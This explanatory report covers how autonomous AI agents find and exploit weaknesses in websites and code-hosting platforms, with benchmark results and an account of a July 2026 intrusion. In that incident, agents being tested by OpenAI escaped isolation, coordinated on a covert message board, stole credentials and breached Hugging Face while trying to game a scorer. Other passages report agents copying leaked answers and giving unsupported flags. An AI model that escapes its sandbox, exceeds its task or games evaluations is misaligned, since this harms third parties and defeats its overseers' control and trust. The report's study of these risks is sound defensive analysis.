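# How autonomous AI agents change the threat to websites and code-hosting platforms

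## What web and code-hosting defences assume about attackers

Websites and code-hosting platforms accept input from strangers. Most of it is harmless but some is hostile, and operators tell the two apart with a few standard controls: limits on how fast a visitor may send requests, filters that block requests resembling known attacks, and people who review what gets through. Operators designed these controls for two adversaries, simple automated programs and skilled humans. An AI agent fits neither description well. It is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next. Zeng, Luo and Li (2026), in *WebMaze*, a study of LLM-based web scanners, report that attackers have already begun to use such agents to automate and scale up their work.

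### Attack surface and threat model

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send it input or get it to act. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also includes the points where an attacker can extract data.

A threat model is a defender's stated assumptions about who may attack, why, by what means, and with how much money and effort. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, organises the exercise around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The guide lists potential adversaries as part of a threat model but advises developers not to model attackers, because describing them in too much detail biases the analysis. Security settings still reflect assumptions about attackers. For example, an operator who caps visitors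 at 60 requests an hour assumes something about what kind of visitor sends more. Organisations seldom publish their threat models, as MDN notes, so outsiders mostly have to infer these assumptions from the controls.

### The website and the code-hosting platform

Even a small public website has a sizeable attack surface. MDN's example, a blog, has a web server, blog software, a login, a comment section, a contact form, third-party scripts and calls to APIs (interfaces through which one program sends requests to another). Anything that comes from a visitor's browser is untrusted. Attacks often happen at the trust boundary, where this input enters the site's own logic.

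A code-hosting platform such as GitHub has all of this and also stores repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. Outsiders can usually propose a change to a public project's code by sending a pull request. Many projects have a build pipeline (also called CI/CD) that automatically tests, builds or publishes code when someone submits a change. Platforms also distribute packages, which are ready-made bundles that other people's software downloads and installs. Some, like Hugging Face, host datasets and AI models.

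The pipeline is unusual because it may routinely run strangers' code. GitHub Security Lab, the platform's research group, warns that submitted code can execute at many points in a modern build, some of them before the build proper starts. GitHub's standard trigger for pull requests therefore withholds write permission and secrets from the job. But some pipelines need them to do their work, and according to GitHub's *Secure use* guide, an attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these privileged pipelines can take over the repository.

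### Rate limits, firewalls and human review

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests one client, account or address may make in a given time. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* page lists limits of 60 requests an hour from each internet address for users who have not logged in and 5,000 an hour for each user who has. GitHub also generally limits requests that create content to 80 a minute and 500 an hour. Five hundred an hour is about one every seven seconds, so the cap is meant to stop floods and does not restrict any plausible human contributor. Many sites also use bot detection, which looks at how often a client visits and the order and timing of the pages it opens, and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs.

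A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of a website and blocks requests that resemble known attacks. One widely used, free set of rules is the Core Rule Set (CRS) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. Its *CRS Documentation* describes the aim as generic attack detection with few false alerts, as one layer of defence among several. The CRS *Anomaly Scoring* page explains that each rule that matches a request adds to a score, and the firewall decides whether to block the request by comparing the total with a threshold. It then scores the site's response separately. The operator's choice of threshold affects how many legitimate visitors are blocked along with attackers.

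Human review means a person checks something before it takes effect or soon after. Project maintainers read pull requests before merging them, moderators check edits, and security staff go through alerts. It is the most flexible of the controls and the most expensive. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades*, a 2026 paper on sorting scanner alerts, calls manual triage the costliest and least automatable stage of managing vulnerabilities.

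### Why leaky controls have worked

None of these controls would stop a patient expert determined to break into one particular site. They have worked tolerably well because few sites face such an attacker, so relying on them means assuming that most attackers have limited resources.

| Assumption | Controls that lean on it | Why it has held |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attackers are fast but dumb | Rate limits, bot detection | Scripts make up in volume for what they lack in judgement, and volume is easy to count |
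| Skilled attackers are few and slow | Human review of alerts, patching at a human pace | Tailored attacks take expertise and labour |
| Attackers reuse attacks, so defenders can recognise them | Web application firewalls | One attack had to serve many targets to repay its cost |
| Accounts and plausible contributions cost human effort | Per-account limits, human review of contributions | Somebody had to write each convincing submission |

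The economics behind the table predate LLMs. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from the condition that an attacker who wants money must satisfy E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including failures, and C is the cost, including that of finding victims and turning access into cash. Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow. An attack is scalable, as spam is, if doubling the number of targets N barely raises the total cost, so that C(2N) is far below 2·C(N). An attack that takes effort per target has a cost proportional to N and can pay only against well-chosen targets.

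Profitable targets are hard to pick out. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, then in Herley's model the attacker needs an observable sign that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. Without it, technically feasible attacks lose money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper on the same theme, concluded that only a tiny fraction of users will ever see an attack that takes per-user effort. Scalable attacks reach everyone, but they are conspicuous, and each wave alerts defenders to the next. Firewall rule sets rely on roughly this pattern, since defenders can soon write a signature for an attack that hits everybody.

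Herley was writing about two billion individual internet users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to software. In its toy model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building a working attack on it (an exploit). An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have left obscure software alone. They could use a generic attack on many victims or a tailored attack on a few, but could almost never tailor attacks to many victims.

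LLMs can lower the cost of an attack because they can do the reading and adapting for each target that used to take a person. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. Carlini and colleagues' argument does not depend on models being better than human experts, and in May 2025 they thought models were worse. In one of their tests, on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found over 600 passwords with a precision above 95%, while a conventional data-loss tool found slightly more than 300 at just under 70%. The model cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but paying people to read the emails would cost far more.

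Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders have been relying on a shortage of human labour and that agents end it. Theirs is a position paper, and it supports the step from "cheaper" to "inevitable" more with argument than with measurement. Agents also do not obviously reduce every part of Herley's C. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, for instance, so thieves with stolen passwords still need accomplices to move the money. Carlini and colleagues would answer that a model can read a victim's files and find better material for extortion. The labour part of the cost seems to have fallen a great deal, and the rest by an unknown amount.

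Speed is harder to assess. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in which agents took many thousands of actions, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) uses the case to show how little time that pace leaves people to respond. The paper also cautions that the account does not establish a measured advantage for attack or defence, because there is no comparable human baseline.

### How an agent differs from a scanner

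OWASP has catalogued 21 kinds of automated attacks on websites, including mass login attempts with stolen passwords, bulk account creation and content scraping. Most of them repeatedly misuse functions that work as intended. The entry closest to what an AI agent does is *OAT-014 Vulnerability Scanning*, in which a program crawls an application and feeds it test inputs to find weaknesses.

A conventional scanner works through a fixed list of checks. It follows links, finds forms, sends prepared inputs and compares the responses with patterns that indicate a flaw. *AWE* (2026), which presents an agent for testing web applications, says such tools are very good at finding well-understood kinds of flaw. They fail where an application handles input in an unusual way or an attack takes several dependent steps, because a scanner cannot devise a check that is not on its list. Static scanners also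 cannot detect flaws in business logic, such as a shop accepting an order for minus three items, as the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out. The survey says the same of zero-days, but that is too strong, since a standard check run against a custom-built form can find a flaw that nobody had reported. Scanners also raise many false alarms, so turning a scan into an intrusion has required a skilled person.

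An agent can take over much of that person's work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, carries out plans towards a goal and changes its environment through tools. A language model alone only takes in text and returns text. The history of penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, shows the difference. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 system, PentestGPT, that could plan an attack but needed a human operator to type every command and paste back the output. Later systems gave the model direct access to the tools, so it no longer needed an operator to do this.

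The software that makes this possible is the harness, which gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. For example, the harness in *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in source code, lets a model read files, search text and run commands, and includes instructions to act as a security auditor. *RealVuln* ran models from several companies this way with the same instructions, which shows that anyone with a harness can swap in a stronger model when one appears.

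Zeng and colleagues examined six publicly available LLM-based scanning and testing systems and found that each one repeatedly gathers information from the site, chooses an action based on what it has already tried, and records the outcome. Such a system might recognise a login form, submit valid credentials and explore the pages behind it, which conventional scanners often fail to do. When a site refuses a request, a conventional scanner moves on to its next check, whereas an agent can use the refusal to decide what to do next.

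Autonomous AI attackers still have limits. *AgentSnare* (2026), which tests ways of misleading such agents, gives its attacker a finite number of tool calls, and real agents are limited at least by money. Because an agent chooses its next step based on what the target returns, a defender can also try to feed it false leads.

### What there is to find

The weaknesses that an attacker may exploit fall into four classes, and defenders need different remedies for each.

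A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it, so no fix exists yet. A known vulnerability is a published flaw that remains exploitable wherever the operator has not installed the fix. The time to exploit is the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack. Operators who patch at a human pace assume it is long. Researchers sometimes use "zero-day" more loosely. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys, describes its attacking agent as "zero-day with respect to the task", which means only that nobody has told the agent which flaw the target has. An agent that succeeds in such a test has rediscovered a known flaw, which is impressive but different from finding a new one.

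A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in software that otherwise works as designed. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* page warns against one example, a pipeline that runs code from an untrusted pull request while it has access to the project's secrets. This can happen even when all the software is up to date, so the project has to notice the mistake and change the setting. An exposed credential is a password, key or token that has leaked or been left where outsiders can read it. Its use is especially hard for a firewall to detect, because a login with a valid password can look like any other login.

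### Three kinds of attacker

"An AI agent attacked a website" can describe three rather different situations.

In the most familiar case, a person picks the target and the aim, and the agents do some or most of the work. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* uses a small version of this set-up, in which the agent gets a plain-language brief, the address of a web application and a list of eight acceptable results, such as reading a secret file, and works out the rest. Chu cites a real example, an espionage campaign disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, and calls it the first orchestrated by AI. The economic reasoning above applies here with little change, since a person is still weighing gain against cost.

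Some accounts present themselves as autonomous bots, opening pull requests or posting comments and claiming that no human is behind them. Platforms can't confirm this from an account's text and timing. A person may be approving each step or typing everything, and would have an obvious reason to blame a machine. Reports about such accounts are therefore good evidence of what the accounts did, but not of how autonomously they acted.

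An agent may also attack a site without being asked to. While doing another task for its operator, perhaps a security exercise confined to a test system, it breaks into something that belongs to a third party. Published threat models mostly leave this case out. Carlini and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues and *AgentSnare* all assume that a hostile person controls the harness and wants the attack to succeed, but here that person may not want the attack at all. Herley's inequality doesn't apply either, because nobody compared the gain with the cost before the attack began, so being too small to be worth robbing doesn't protect a site. The agent is limited by the access and budget its operator gave it for the original task, and the owner of the attacked site controls neither.

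## How AI agents find and exploit weaknesses, and how well they do in tests

Most public knowledge about how AI agents carry out attacks comes from tests in which researchers point an agent at a deliberately vulnerable system and record what it does. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, small exercises in which the attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The tests are useful for seeing how an agent works through a target and where it goes wrong, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often it would break into a real website.

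### The loop, step by step

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent keeps track of its work as it repeatedly acts and reads the result. Its notes sit in the model's prompt next to the task and the list of tools, and grow with every step. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so these agents summarise their earlier findings when the notes get too long.

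One of the published runs shows the cycle on a site that handles customer orders. The agent explored the site and found order receipts. By step 9 it had confirmed that the site didn't check who was requesting them, a weakness called an insecure direct object reference. It could then have searched the orders for the one with the flag, but it spent six steps guessing at unrelated pages and found the flag at step 22, after going back to the orders.

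Reconnaissance takes up most of an agent's work. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps in 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges in web security and other fields such as cryptography and forensics. Reconnaissance accounted for 52% of the steps, analysis of possible vulnerabilities for 19% and exploitation for 15%. On a website, much of the reconnaissance would consist of requests that the operator can see and count.

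Some harnesses divide the work among several agents. In the most elaborate of Bouchari and colleagues' designs, a planner explores the target and writes a plan, an executor carries it out, and an evaluator scores each proposed action and sends weak ones back. This team and a single agent, both running OpenAI's GPT-5, each solved 19 of 30 challenges at least once in three tries. The team was more consistent, solving 16 challenges every time compared with the single agent's 12, and cheaper, at an average of $0.59 per challenge instead of $0.90. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, also solved 19, with no special engineering for security work. The choice of model mattered much more than dividing the work, as a single agent running the older GPT-4.1 solved only nine.

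### What reasoning adds

Unlike a conventional scanner, an agent can investigate why a test failed and use the source code or an error message to design a better one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, describes one such case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attacked V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent started with an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error in the normal one. It worked out what caused the fault, built an input that made the normal version read memory it shouldn't have, and used what it learned there to run its own code. The test had several standard protections switched off, and GPT-5.4 could not repeat the attack with them on.

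Agents also sometimes exploit a different flaw from the one they were assigned. In the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured the flag this way 69 times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the agent had found a more useful weakness in nearby code. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. In some cases, the model may have recalled a known flaw in an older software version instead of discovering one.

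Source code helps, but a strong model can work without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes SRE-Bench, a test in which models must work out how compiled programs function without seeing the source. Given four tries at each of 262 compiled files built from 19 programs, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2%. The programs came from private projects, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

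### Finding a flaw and using it

If a test records only whether the agent got in, a failure could mean that the agent never found the flaw or that it found it but couldn't exploit it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of failure in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They collected 70 web applications with known vulnerabilities and rebuilt each one from scratch before every run. The agent first had to name the vulnerability by its number in the public CVE catalogue. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer and had it attempt the attack anyway. In half of the conditions, the agent also had a library of proof-of-concept templates, which are example attacks on known flaws.

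Five open-source agents, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 50 of the applications. Yu and colleagues emphasise a large gap between exploitation, where the best agent reached 90%, and reconnaissance, which stalled at around 50%. However, the 90% comes from runs with the templates and the 50% from runs without them. Most of the gap disappears when the conditions match:

| Condition | Agent named the flaw | Agent exploited the flaw, with its identity known |
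|---|---|---|
| Without templates | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With templates | 84–90% | 62–90% |

With templates, four of the five agents were better at naming flaws than at exploiting them. Access to published attack knowledge made the big difference, and a real attacker can supply that too. So the sites most exposed to such agents are probably those running software with well-documented, unpatched flaws.

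There is good evidence that agents overlook flaws they could exploit. In 51 cases without templates, one of Yu and colleagues' agents failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it once told what it was. Bouchari and colleagues found much the same in 30 web challenges covering 14 classes of vulnerability. The benchmark's creators have not released solutions, so the researchers solved all 30 challenges by hand to see where the agents went wrong. The planner failed to recognise the right vulnerability in seven challenges. In the other 23, the agents exploited it in 19 and failed in four.

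### Where the loop breaks

Claude Code and the best purpose-built agent team failed on the same kinds of challenge, which Bouchari and colleagues interpret as evidence of fundamental limits in how LLMs reason about security. Their failure analysis only partly supports this. The agents failed at cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run a script in another visitor's browser, because they had no browser to test with. They failed at a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two actions happen at nearly the same time, partly because the purpose-built agents could take only one action at a time. Anyone building a harness could give the agents a browser and let them take simultaneous actions.

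The agents' difficulty with business-logic flaws is harder to dismiss. To exploit a flaw in a site's workflow, an agent has to understand what the site is supposed to do and work out how to abuse it, but the agents mostly kept looking for standard technical weaknesses.

Long attacks also fail when the agent loses track of what it has learned. In a blind SQL injection, the site never displays the data the attacker wants, so the attacker has to infer it piece by piece from a long series of responses. As the record of these responses filled the context window, the model's reasoning got worse. One single-agent design exploited 77% of the 70 applications with Gemini 3 Pro but only 64% with GPT-5. Based on their logs, Yu and colleagues suspect that long error messages similarly distracted GPT-5.

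Some agents abandon a good approach or persist too long with a bad one. In one run, Bouchari and colleagues' agent had found a way past a site's input filter by step 31, then spent most of its remaining steps searching the site's images for the flag. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied the second problem in a task where the agent had to find a value, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value to finish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. In most of the failed runs, the model never found the value, although it had looked as if the model was forgetting it. In at least some of these runs, it kept trying to log in to one service when the information was on another.

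The researchers tested this explanation by sending the agent a short hint about which service was which. As a control, they sent a message of the same length with no useful content. Across 87 matched pairs of runs, the agent found the value 95% of the time with the hint and 66% with the control message. Once it had the value, it nearly always finished the task.

They repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the effect reversed. This model found the value in 99% of runs with the useless message and in 79% with the hint. It also completed 36% of the runs in which it had found the value, whereas the older model had completed 98%. Shao and colleagues don't know why. A defence designed around one model's weaknesses could easily stop working when the attacker switches to a newer one.

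False findings are the least well measured of these problems. A wrong flag simply scores nothing, and Yu and colleagues' measure of reconnaissance counts the flaws an agent identified correctly without penalising wrong guesses. Agents do make claims they can't support. In one of the runs that Milner and colleagues examined, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and gave a flag anyway, which happened to be correct. Nobody grades an agent's findings on a real target, and false findings did turn up in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. But as Carlini and colleagues' arithmetic showed, an attacker with many targets can tolerate a fair number of them.

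### Scores since 2024

In 2024, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of known vulnerabilities. The figure spread widely, but Yu and colleagues point out that agents in early work of this kind succeeded far less often when they had no description of the flaw. Researchers have since built larger and harder tests, and models now do well on several of them.

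CVE-Bench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities, is the well-known benchmark closest to this report's subject because it mostly tests attacks on web applications. By September 2026 OpenAI had stopped using it because its models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. *CyberGym*, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. The best systems in the original study succeeded about 20% of the time. By June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

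ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can go from triggering a flaw, which usually just crashes the program, to building a working attack. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to use the flaw to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and retrieve a flag. A second AI system reads the record of each success and rejects the result if the agent used a different flaw.

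With the standard protections off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. Wang and colleagues then reran the successful attacks with protections such as memory randomisation, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where code and data are stored.

| Model and setting | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
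|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, protections off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, protections on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, protections off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, protections on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

The protections stopped most of the attacks, though Mythos Preview still succeeded nearly half as often against V8 as it did without them. Costs were low: GPT-5.5's attempts averaged an estimated $34.55 each, including failures, or about $260 per working exploit with protections off.

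Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI reports 42.4% on ExploitGym for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and capped the amount of text the model could produce instead of the time. It also kept the test environment offline, a sensible precaution because an intrusion in July 2026 began during an ExploitGym run. The set-up can make a large difference to scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13% in Wang and colleagues' study and almost 26% in the June 2026 results that Neowin reported.

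The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The doubling-time estimate assumes 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process). The newest models are starting to become too capable for the tests behind it to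 measure well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI's simulated intrusions look more like a real attack because the agent has to complete a sequence of steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated enterprise, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulations, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presents this as a sign that the gains are not confined to one company. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos has completed all of AISI's simulations.

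### From a benchmark to a real site

ExploitGym contains no web applications, but it is still relevant to websites because many of them run on Linux and use programs that the benchmark covers, such as OpenSSL for encryption and FFmpeg for video. An attacker would first have to find a way to deliver a malicious input to that software through the site, whereas an agent in the benchmark has direct access to it.

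Every capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge contains a deliberate flaw, so an agent has good reason to keep trying after 30 failed attempts. A real site may have no weakness that the agent can exploit, and an agent that can't recognize this will waste its operator's money. ExploitGym is more realistic in this respect because nobody has shown that all its tasks can be solved. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up too early after deciding that a flaw was unusable, and Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6.

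Test targets also rarely have active defences. Yu and colleagues used applications without any, and cite earlier work in which agents did much worse when a web application firewall intercepted their requests. Agents in tests also don't need to avoid notice. In ExploitGym, an agent can request a fresh copy of the target at any time, whereas a real server that kept crashing would probably attract someone's attention.

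Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive use, published one of the few measurements of how well such models avoid detection in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The gap was much larger on Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which involves finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The evasion scores come from a small set of tasks, but they suggest that the improvement from Sol to Astra hurts defenders who watch for intruders less than those who rely on their software having no exploitable flaws.

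Leaked answers are another problem. Milner and colleagues traced 1,056 correct flags back to their origin. In 72.9% of cases, the agent had carried out an observable attack. In another 10.9%, it had worked out the answer through reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. Counting only observed attacks lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%.

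These shortcuts don't all matter equally to a site owner. In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it, and this still matters because a real attacker could get in by finding an exposed password. Only 17 cases involved memory or an outside source, but memorised and published answers are what make a score misleading, and they can have a large effect. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a study in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of challenges and 6.3% on live competitions.

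OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on V8, was also inflated by exposure to old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the drop may come from different scoring, since the original test gives partial credit and counts the best results from five attempts. Memory can't explain all of Astra's results, because the model discovered and used two zero-days while working on the new set.

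Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and general-purpose tools. When they extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, and all the models together solved 239. An attacker who doesn't care which site he breaks into can also tolerate a low success rate if each attempt costs little.

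Sources disagree on how far these findings extend to well-defended systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system kernel to attack, with up to 64 helper agents and no advice. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, on a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours. Both results may be right, because the targets and resources differed. The disagreement matters little for most websites, because few are as well defended as a modern browser.

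Access to the strongest models is a more practical constraint. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the providers' safeguards disabled under programmes for approved researchers. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tool. But they tested the filters only with ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get round them.

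## Intrusions that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for AI models and datasets, without being told to. They were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark described above, and attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to pass the benchmark. This is the best-documented case of its kind, because both companies have published long accounts of it and three outside researchers have studied the agents' own records. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal, and Anthropic has reported that its models took unwanted actions on several real websites.

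### How a benchmark run became an attack

OpenAI ran two models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records.

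Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, because the assigned flaw can't be used in the way the task demands. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the impossible share higher, at roughly 30% to 40%. Agents with an impossible task and a budget that lasted for days had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat, and many did.

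OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages. They also used that service as a message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. They count about 700 agents that went on to join the attack. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

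In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

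The two accounts overlap. On 8 July, agents were already asking one another for evaluation material stored on Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents may have had different reasons. Still, Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' written reasoning, where the most common reason was curiosity about the scorer. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

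### Inside Hugging Face

The agents started with credentials that other people had left exposed. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the platform, and posted them on the board. The tokens let the agents do what ordinary users can do, including uploading datasets.

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, so its servers open files made by strangers. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the tokens uploaded a malicious dataset, and the server that processed it exposed some of its internal files, including production credentials. Over 11 hours later, another agent used a different flaw in the same pipeline to run commands on a server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls this pipeline the place where AI platforms are uniquely exposed. This description seems a little too narrow,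 since any site that converts or previews visitors' files has a similar trust boundary.

The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, the servers that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. They collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the company's private network and its internal messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731 MB file from one user's account, and stored part of what they took in public repositories on Hugging Face.

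On 13 July, they used a stolen key to change one of the company's private source repositories. They opened a draft pull request and triggered the build pipeline, which ran their code. The draft was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached a release or the live service.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of them failed, according to the company's findings reported in Fortune (2026). The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host there. It also checked the software packages and container images it distributes and found them clean.

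Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His evidence is that it sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is a good reason to think the agents weren't trying to destroy anything, but they could still do damage unintentionally. A week earlier, agents in the same kind of test had used OpenAI's package service so heavily that it stopped working.

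Hugging Face was one of several outsiders affected. The agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

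The attack weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut it down. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since none of them had been discussing a shared deadline. The others continued until Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July.

### Who knew, and when

When Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, it did not know who was behind it. The AI agents responsible were running on OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI was unaware of what they had done.

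| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents working on ExploitGym. The on-call team advises that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its package service, and takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests on a rebuilt service. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. |
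| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it doesn't know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert shows OpenAI unusual activity on its internal systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

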